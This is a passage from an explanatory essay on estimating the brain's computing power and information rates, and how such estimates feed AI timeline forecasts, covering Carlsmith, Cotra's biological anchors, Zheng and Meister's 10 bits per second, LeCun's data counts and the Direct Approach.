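With other assumptions, Carlsmith gets anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a shorter summary of his work, calls the assumed values "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so it may not be possible to assign a definite share of it to naming pictures. He compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Still, getting far above 10¹⁷ this way would take fairly extreme assumptions, which he treats as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

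### Limits from energy and communication

Carlsmith's limit method starts from the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 310 kelvin, the temperature of the brain, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

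20 joules per second ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one and so erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer on the brain's energy budget could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Current multiplier circuit designs erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which would reduce the limit to about 10¹⁹.

The energy argument does not set a strict limit on the computation needed to match the brain, because a computer can in theory do any calculation while erasing almost nothing, as long as it keeps enough information to run the steps backwards. If the brain worked like that, the argument would fail. Carlsmith doubts that it does, because the brain seems far too wasteful. A single spike in the cortex releases at least 10¹⁰ times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. He therefore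 thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, though he bases this more on the brain's inefficiency than on Landauer's principle.

The communication method, which he examined only briefly, infers the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested that the brain sends about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 chip moves more data than that at both scales, so if the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as the chip, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less should be enough. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher figure, because storing one byte for each synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

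AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a measure designed for supercomputers. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the rate at which a machine can follow the links in a large random network. If each synapse is a link and each spike follows it once, the calculation for the brain is

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The best supercomputer in November 2014 reached 2.3 × 10¹³, just above the bottom of that range. Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. AI Impacts guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $100 per hour in about seven to thirteen years. According to its *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Moravec's estimate implied that hardware matching the brain was already available at this price, and Kurzweil's implied that it would be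 in about four years.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the result into 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two measures in a few supercomputers. This is higher than most of Carlsmith's range, although both calculations start with nearly the same number of spikes arriving at synapses. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike, while the supercomputers performed 500 to 600 for each link they followed. That ratio may be a poor guide to the brain. AI Impacts quotes an Intel director who thought supercomputers had become so fast at arithmetic relative to moving data that their arithmetic speed hardly predicted their overall performance. If the brain's balance favors arithmetic less, it would need fewer operations than the conversion suggests.

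### Copying a brain or doing its work

The highest published figures mostly come from people who included more biological detail. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a human brain, meaning to run a working copy of it on a computer. Their estimate depended on how much of the brain's detail the copy had to reproduce.

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s required |
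|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Chemical processes inside cells | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Participants at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spikes and cell chemistry, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample. He also thinks the figure for spikes should be 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if it is calculated like the rest of the table, using 10¹⁵ components, 10 FLOPs per component per step and 1,000 steps per second.

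Both figures are well above Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10¹⁷, partly because they include an update for every component at every step. An emulation also has to work the way a brain does, while Carlsmith would accept any program that gives equally good answers. The lower rows of the table are therefore relevant to his estimate only if the brain's abilities depend on details at that level.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers thought the details of neurons mattered. In 2015 he counted computations that dendrites and other parts of a neuron might perform, and got about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, nearly two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer he compared it with. This is close to the total implied by Beniaguev's seven-layer network. Both figures are too high if the same information can pass through a dendrite's branches in a simpler form. Dario Amodei, then a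 technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested one reason to expect this. In his example, a simple neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOPs per step. Giving it ten dendrites that each process their own share of the inputs raises the total only to 1,120.

### Why the budget has no date attached

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain at cognitive tasks, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

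Computers had already reached Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when he published it. Ten V100s, at about $10,000 each, could perform that many. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of his plausible range. The wait for hardware parity in the date formula was therefore probably over, leaving only the lag, which Carlsmith doesn't estimate. He points out that even if very intelligent aliens could write a program that matched the brain on an existing computer, we could infer little from that about when people will manage it.

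Moravec could reply that researchers had only recently gained access to such machines and he had always expected them to need some time for trial and error. But then the length of the delay has to be estimated from something other than the brain. Machine learning offers one way to estimate it, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. If someone can estimate how much compute training needs, part of the software problem becomes another hardware problem.

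### The computation in a lifetime

A person is the only known example of a system that learned to do everything people do. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain is worth somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a tenfold margin either side of Carlsmith's central figure, then by that age it has performed

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

His full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives a total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been a very large but feasible training run in 2020. A thousand V100s at top speed could perform it in about four months, and the largest training runs have since gone well beyond it.

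The lifetime figure would be a good estimate of training compute if machines learned as efficiently as people, but in 2020 they often needed far more practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go against itself during training. A person playing ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and the lifetime figure leaves out whatever computation it would take to reproduce that inheritance. How much this omission matters depends partly on what evolution can pass on.

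### What the genome can pass on

Moravec argued that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, and each is one of four, so it carries at most two bits per letter, or about 6 × 10⁹ bits (750 million bytes) in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so recording the destination of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. Carlsmith also cites a version of this argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

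The genome therefore can't contain a finished brain the way a file contains a trained neural network, but it could contain rules for building a brain. A rule that cells of one type should connect to nearby cells of another can determine millions of connections without listing any of them. Growth under such rules, along with experience, has to supply the detail that the genome doesn't specify.

The genome's small size is mildly encouraging for anyone estimating training compute, because it means that a person inherits little compared with what the adult brain contains. But a short set of rules can be the result of an enormous search, and the genome's length doesn't show how many animals failed before evolution found it. The genome argument is therefore a poor reason to think that the computation a brain does in one lifetime would be enough to train a machine.

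### From anchors to dates

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main example was a program that could do skilled professional work through a computer, so her target did not require physical tasks.

Cotra considered six reference points, or anchors, for the training compute that such a program would need. The lowest was the computation in a human lifetime, around 10²⁴ FLOP before any adjustment for the possibility that machines might learn less efficiently. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The total is roughly that size if the animals alive at any one time together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶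 seconds.

Three of the anchors in between assumed a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as the brain. Cotra estimated how many training examples it would need from how the data requirements of existing networks grew with their size. The three anchors differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. If an example takes a year of experience instead of a second, the same number of examples requires about 30 million times as much computation. The remaining anchor treated the genome as a set of adjustable numbers that evolution had trained, with about one number for each byte.

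To turn these amounts into dates, she forecast the largest training run that anyone could and would pay for in each year. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the required computation every two to three years. She also expected spending on a single run to rise from about $1 billion in 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's economy. She then gave each anchor a probability, with most of the weight on the three neural-network anchors, and combined the results. Her median date was around 2050.

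The choice of anchor affects the predicted date much more than the estimate of the brain's computation does. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. If cheaper hardware and better methods together double the effective computation every 15 months, 56 doublings take about seventy years. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans only 13 doublings, which take less than seventeen years at the same pace.

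In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her reasons was that AI might not have to learn every kind of professional work first. If it could automate much of AI research, it could help develop the rest, and it might learn to do that research from fairly short tasks. She therefore gave more weight to the anchors that require less computation. She made this change without any new measurement of the brain, which fits Carlsmith's view that the brain alone doesn't provide a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, went further and rejected the biological anchors as a basis for forecasting.

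### The case for a higher requirement

Some critics thought forecasts like these set the requirement too low. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a pharmaceutical company, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had studied semiconductor physics. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to include physical work by robots.

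They do not assume that AI must use as much computation as the brain. It might need less, because evolution worked under constraints that engineers can avoid, or more, because early versions of a technology are usually poor. They give an 80 percent chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of their brain estimate, or roughly 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ is below that range. Part of the disagreement is about neurons, but they are also asking about the software people will have by 2043, while Carlsmith assumes the right software and asks how much computation would be enough to run it.

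Hardware cost depends heavily on how much computation is needed. At 2020 prices, a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needed $100,000 worth of V100 chips, or about $4 per hour over three years of continuous use, not counting electricity. A machine running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would have needed a million of the chips, at about $380,000 per hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more cost-efficient within 15 years. They gave a 16 percent chance that the running cost of AGI would fall below $25 per hour by 2043.

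That is one of ten steps whose probabilities they multiply to get 0.4 percent. The others include inventing the algorithms (60 percent), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40 percent), building cheap and capable robots (60 percent), and avoiding derailment by war (70 percent). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

The brain estimate contributes less to their conclusion than one might expect. If the running cost were certain to fall far enough and nothing else changed, their overall probability would rise from 0.4 to about 2.5 percent. The computing requirement also affects their 46 percent chance that manufacturers could make enough chips and supply enough power. If that step were certain too, the total would be a little over 5 percent. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's figure could therefore still share most of their pessimism, which comes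 from their doubts about algorithms, learning, robots and politics.

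## The view from bit rates: how much information people take in and act on

Moravec, Carlsmith and most of their critics count operations inside the brain. Psychologists have long used information theory to measure the brain's output, in bits per second, as a person does a task. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from most of a century and found rates of only around 10 bits per second, even for experts and record holders. Starting from that number gives a forecaster a very different impression of what a machine has to match than starting from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

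### Ten bits per second

An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or 2 per second. At 5 characters per word and about 1 bit per character, this comes to

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

The figure of 1 bit per character comes from Shannon and is low because English is so predictable. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry log₂(27), or 4.75 bits, and the typist would seem to produce nearly 48 bits per second. But typists rely on the predictability and slow down drastically when they copy random letters. Most people also type well below expert speed. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second.

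Slow fingers might explain the typist's rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023 and spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵ (the paper prints 10¹⁶, but its 65 bits are right). Cherry therefore took in

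65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second.

Competitors tend to spend about as much time studying as solving. If their hands were the main limit, solving should take much longer.

Memorising a pack of cards gives a similar result. A shuffled pack has 52!, or about 2²²⁶, possible orders. The 2018 record holder in Speed Cards studied a pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after five minutes had passed, a rate of 17.7 bits per second of study. Memorising a long string of ones and zeros is slower. The record is 1,467 digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

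The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second, for pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. Some of their estimates are loose. For Tetris, they allow at most 36 ways to place a piece, which is 5.2 bits, and three or four pieces per second. That should give 16 to 21 bits per second, but they report about 7. An error of this size makes little difference to their argument, because they want to explain a gap of a factor of a hundred million.

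### A billion bits per second coming in

The other side of the gap is the rate at which the senses collect information. Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that people use for colour and daylight vision. Experimenters can estimate how much information a nerve cell transmits by repeating the same stimulus many times, which shows how much of the response is noise. One cone transmits about 270 bits per second, so for one eye

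6 million cones × 270 bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second.

Much less information leaves the eye than enters it. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and a strong stimulus can make them fire an average of 50 spikes per second, each carrying about 2 bits. The nerve's capacity is therefore about 100 megabits (10⁸ bits) per second.

*The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives different estimates of these rates: 10¹⁰ bits per second arrive at the retina, 10⁶ leave it through the optic nerve, 10⁴ reach the input layer of the visual cortex, and 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness. Zheng and Meister's figure for the optic nerve is 100 times higher because they assume the nerve is firing at a high rate, while the review's figure is based on only one bit per second per fibre. Both sets of estimates imply that people act on a tiny fraction of the information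 that reaches their eyes.

Zheng and Meister divide a rounded 10⁹ bits per second by 10 and get a ratio of 10⁸. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister complains that psychologists have mostly studied effects that change performance by a factor of two. Meister told Scientific American that the ratio would be smaller if people could pursue a thousand thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each, but people seem to manage only one at a time, and nobody knows why.

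The puzzle also affects estimates of the brain's computing power. Zheng and Meister describe a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many results from experiments on how monkeys make decisions. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and deciding, has about a billion neurons. If decisions need only a few thousand neurons, an estimate based on all the brain's neurons could be far too high. But Zheng and Meister think it more likely that neuroscientists don't yet understand what the rest do.

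A few variables can often describe the activity of thousands of neurons, and Carlsmith counted this as evidence for a lower estimate of the computation needed. Zheng and Meister suspect that the experiments themselves may produce this result, because an animal that spends a whole session choosing between the same two stimuli gives its neurons little else to represent. In ordinary life, people switch between brief tasks every few tenths of a second, and making tea involves 45 of them. Zheng and Meister suggest that this switching may be why the brain needs so many neurons. If so, recordings from such experiments are of little use for estimating how much computation ordinary behaviour takes.

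### The forecast for machines

The final version of Zheng and Meister's paper, published in *Neuron*, includes one paragraph on machines. They write that machines will clearly excel at any task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". They say the debate about whether self-driving cars will match human drivers "already seems quaint", since roads, bridges and junctions were designed for creatures that process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they write, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process kilobits per second, and people will be too slow to use them safely.

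This forecast depends less on the figure of 10 bits per second than it seems to. An old dial-up modem carried up to 50,000 bits per second, as The Transmitter points out. If a machine only had to match a person's information rate, the date formula would put parity decades in the past. The doubling that Zheng and Meister cite is in computing power, and they don't estimate how many operations driving or any other task would take. Without such an estimate, the doubling time can't give a date, even if the number of operations is a good measure of a task's difficulty.

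Meister's description of driving suggests that part of the work is selecting information. A driver's eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer, and Meister says each of these tasks needs "a different 10 bits of information". The driver has to pick out the ten bits that matter from about a billion bits per second. A machine has to make that selection too before its ability to act on kilobits per second becomes an advantage.

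### What the count leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. If these are included, he told The New York Times, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, calling that part of the argument "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a letter in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) cites the letter as an example of how unwelcome the claim has been.

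Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in how much information people can send, offers a number for posture. It considers 14 groups of joints, allows each group ten possible positions and samples them ten times per second:

14 × log₂(10) bits × 10 per second = 465 bits per second.

The figure of 465 bits per second is probably too high as a count of what a person chooses. Joints move together, and an elbow's position is mostly predictable from where it was a tenth of a second earlier, just as a typist's next letter is partly predictable from the previous ones, which makes 4.75 bits per letter too high. Ten positions per joint is also too coarse to describe movements as fine as threading a needle. Still, replacing 10 bits per second with 465 would only reduce Zheng and Meister's ratio from a hundred million to about two million.

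Zheng and Meister calculated a rate for one fairly automatic behaviour in a fly. They used recordings from other researchers, who had tethered the fly, rotated its visual surroundings and measured how hard it tried to turn. The rate was 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about the same kind of motion. This suggests that automatic control can have a low rate too. However, the recordings cover only one dimension of flight, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that a freely moving insect may achieve a higher rate.

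Zheng and Meister's more general answer is that nobody can assign an information rate to behaviour without first specifying a task. If someone scratches a toe, an observer who measures the movement in microns will count more bits than one who measures it in centimetres. A task such as typing determines which differences matter. Zheng and Meister accept that the body's sensory and motor signals are fast and complicated, but they assign these signals to an "outer brain". They reserve the 10 bits per second for an "inner brain" that combines goals, memories and a little sensory information to decide what to do.

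The disagreement with Sauerbrei is therefore partly about definition, but the definition doesn't always give a low number. If the task is to stay upright on a moving bus, small corrections at the ankles affect the outcome and ought to count. Zheng and Meister's examples are mostly tasks with a short list of possible results, like keystrokes or the order of a pack of cards. They say that a rate would be hard even to define for an activity like dancing.

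*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026) tries to explain how so few choices can produce such complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times per second which face to turn or which practised sequence to use. For each turn, the person must also position the fingers, steady the grip and correct by touch, but the rate of 10 bits per second counts only the decisions. On this account, that rate describes "the slowest and most compressed part of the full system". The spinal cord, the cerebellum, practised movements and the mechanics of the cube produce the rest of the behaviour.

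Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could operate a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as "Siri: sip beer". Those words are enough only if the exoskeleton's software can already find the glass, grip it and bring it to the person's mouth without spilling. Anyone building the whole system would also have to solve this control problem, which the command's low bit rate leaves out.

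### How much a person stores

If people take in so little, they should not need much memory. Zheng and Meister start with an upper limit on what the brain could hold. About 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each make 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. They then estimate what a person could acquire by taking in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years:

10 bits per second × 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 4 gigabytes.

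The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The total is about 5 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of the brain's storage capacity, so they conclude that the brain has room to store things very wastefully.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle) had reached an even lower figure. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) he used experiments on how quickly people take in and forget material, along with estimates of how much they must know to perform as they do. His results clustered around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Like Zheng and Meister, he thought the brain had far more capacity than this requires, and he speculated that the surplus helps people recall facts flexibly.

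A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That is 200 times the information Zheng and Meister think a person acquires in a century, but only a fiftieth of their upper limit for the brain. The first comparison would suggest that such a model already has more than enough memory, and the second that it is still much too small.

The 5-gigabyte figure assumes that nothing enters the brain faster than 10 bits per second, so it isn't independent evidence that people operate at that rate. Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain stores a great deal unconsciously, and respond by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this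 new range perfectly would take log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. Because the statistics of a scene are much the same everywhere in the visual field, the brain can apply the same adjustment throughout.

That seems a good answer for simple statistics like the angles of edges, but it is less convincing for a child learning how a cup tips over, or for a skill like cycling. Learning to ride requires calibrating balance, muscle control and posture to a particular body and bicycle, and nobody has shown how many bits that takes. Zheng and Meister reply that there is no convincing proposal for how such information would get past the limit.

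The 50-terabyte figure assumes that the brain stores memories mainly in the strength of its synapses, and Cook lists evidence against this. Most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, last only about two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that neurons keep long-term memories in their patterns of gene activity instead. If he is right, counting synapses may not give an upper limit on memory.

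### The four-year-old and the internet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, uses a data count to argue that language models are missing something. He ran AI research at Meta and then left to found AMI, a company that builds models of the physical world. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly one megabyte per second:

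16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10⁶ bytes per second = 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes.

LeCun rounds this up to 10¹⁴ bytes, about the size of the text a large language model trains on. He says a person would need 400,000 years to read that text, which is about right for someone reading at normal speed for eight hours a day. He concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes a 2026 talk in which he gave the same figures for all the text on the internet.

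At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, the child's total over the same 16,000 hours is 72 megabytes. The table shows the total at different points between the eye and behaviour.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total in 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ bytes |
| Optic nerve, firing hard (Zheng and Meister) | 10⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
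| Optic nerve (LeCun) | 8 × 10⁶ | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ bytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes |

Whether the child or the language model has had more data depends on which bits are counted. If we count at the cones, the child has had over a hundred times as much data as the model, which would suggest that machines need far more experience of the world. If we count behaviour instead, the model has had over a million times as much as the child. That would suggest that machines already have more than enough data and need better ways of learning from it.

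LeCun's own research gives a reason not to rely on the larger numbers. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he explains that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, where most details are unpredictable. His alternative, JEPA, trains a network to form a simplified description of a scene and make predictions about that description. Someone who drops a bottle can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. By LeCun's account, then, a good learner should discard much of the 10¹⁴ bytes.

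But the learner may still need to see the detail to find out what to discard. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a network that learned to sort about a million photographs into a thousand categories. Each photograph contained 1.2 million bits, and its category label contained about 10. For the whole collection, the photographs total 1.2 trillion bits and the labels 10 million, which a person could process in about twelve days at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second. AlexNet's answers contained only as much information as the labels, but nobody could have trained it without the photographs. Similarly, a child might act on 10 bits per second and still need to take in far more than that to learn.

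The total number of bytes does little to support LeCun's conclusion about text, because equal totals can't show that one kind of data is enough and the other isn't. People who are blind from birth also grow up without any of the visual data he counts, although they still have touch, hearing and a body to explore with. His better argument is that written text leaves out much of how objects move and respond. As evidence, he points to the absence of domestic robots and of Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Zheng and Meister draw the opposite conclusion from the same unfinished technology, because they think the debate about driving is already out of date.

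### How much text it takes to tell a model from a person

Researchers can also use information theory to compare the quality of what people and machines produce, without counting bits per second. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), written for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. If that is more text than a job requires, they reason, the model could do the job about as well as a person.

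Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose an ideal judge knows these probabilities and how likely a human writer is to choose each token. If the next token is one that people choose slightly more often than the model does, the odds shift slightly towards a human author. The average shift in the logarithm of the odds is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

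Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats per token and the judge starts with even odds. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the judge needs ln(99), or about 4.6 nats of evidence, so

4.6 nats ÷ 0.01 nats per token = 460 tokens,

or about a page of text. At a divergence of 0.001 nats, the judge would need about ten pages. A real judge doesn't know the exact probabilities and would need more text than that, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for how much slower a human judge would be.

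To get from text to training compute, they use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how well models predict text after different amounts of training. One of the best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Under that formula, the divergence is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.154 power of training compute. Making the divergence ten times smaller, so that a judge needs ten times as much text, takes about 3 million times as much compute. That is between 21 and 22 doublings, which would take a little over nine years at the recent pace of one every 5.2 months. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent, and the formula would have to hold far beyond the models that DeepMind fitted it to.

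Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper limit on the training compute that AI would need, because other ways of making a capable system may take less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. Their method improves on comparing raw totals because it sets a standard for performance and doesn't depend on how many bits enter a child's eye. However, the divergence is an average over tokens, and some tokens matter much more than others. A model might write a long proof in a perfectly human style but make one fatal mistake, which would barely affect the average. A model that wrote better than people would also count as further from human performance, because its text would be easy to tell apart from theirs. The method covers only work that people can do in text, so by itself it gives no date for machines that can do physical tasks.

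Researchers often judge language models by a closely related measure, perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token of a real text as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. An extra 0.01 nats of divergence per token raises perplexity by about 1 percent.

A forecaster who tracks only perplexity can also miss gains in ability. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. This can make it much better at writing software, for example, without making it any better at predicting what a person would write next.

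## The objection that rates do not measure how hard a task is to solve

A brain-based forecast usually expresses what a machine has to match as a single rate, in bits or operations per second. Critics object that a task's difficulty has several separate measures, and that knowing one may reveal little about the others. These include how much information the answer contains, how many operations a program needs to produce it, how long the program is, and how hard the program is to find. Finding the program can be far harder than running it.

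### Factoring a 270-digit number

Factoring a large number shows how much these amounts of computation can differ. In 2001 the security company RSA published RSA-896, an 896-bit number, as a challenge to find the two primes that multiply to give it. Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic found them in September 2026 with the help of Claude, the company's language model. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

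In Shannon's sense, the answer contains no information for someone who already has the number. A whole number has only one set of prime factors, so nothing remains uncertain:

H(factors | number) = log₂(1/1) = 0 bits.

The smaller prime is at most 448 bits long. At 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's rate for human behaviour, a person could pass it on in about 45 seconds.

Finding it takes an enormous number of operations. The researchers who factored an 829-bit number in 2020 used the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, or

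2,700 years × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 2.1 × 10⁹ steps per second ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

The number field sieve is the standard method for factoring numbers of this size. By its usual formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as many steps, or roughly 10²¹. A machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, would need about twelve days. An ordinary processor can check the answer with only 49 multiplications, because each prime fits into seven 64-bit pieces.

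A program's length is a poor guide to how long it runs. A program that tries every possible divisor is only a few lines long, but it might have to test 2⁴⁴⁸ (about 7 × 10¹³⁴) numbers. Software for the number field sieve is many thousands of lines long and makes the factoring feasible. A program that just prints the two primes is very short and finishes instantly, but nobody could write it until someone had found the primes.

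The work of finding a good method is hard to quantify. People had been factoring numbers for centuries before the mathematician John Pollard proposed the idea behind the number field sieve in 1988. Weis started from software that others had written, so the 10²¹ steps don't include any of that work. The number of steps also depends on the method, and a better one could need far fewer.

The table compares these costs with the nearest estimates for the brain.

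| Cost | Factoring RSA-896 | Nearest estimate for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer | 0 bits, given the number | 10 bits per second of behaviour |
| Operations to run a program | About 10²¹ in total | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Length of the program | A few lines to many thousands | At most 6 × 10⁹ bits in the genome, before any learning |
| Finding the program | Centuries of mathematics | Unknown; Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP |

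Factoring is an extreme case, and it doesn't show that seeing or talking is hard in the same way. But a forecaster who wants to predict when human-level AI will arrive needs the kind of estimate in the bottom row of the table, and most brain estimates belong in the rows above it.

### Lanier and Russell on software

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier thought forecasters like Moravec and Kurzweil had paid too little attention to software. In Edge's *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, he described "a reverse Moore's Law": as chips became rapidly more powerful, the trend known as Moore's law, programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the extra power. He acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he thought the core techniques for making software had not kept up with hardware. He saw no evidence that faster chips would overcome these problems without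 new intellectual achievements. He also wondered whether software was unwieldy only because people made mistakes, or whether it was inherently so.

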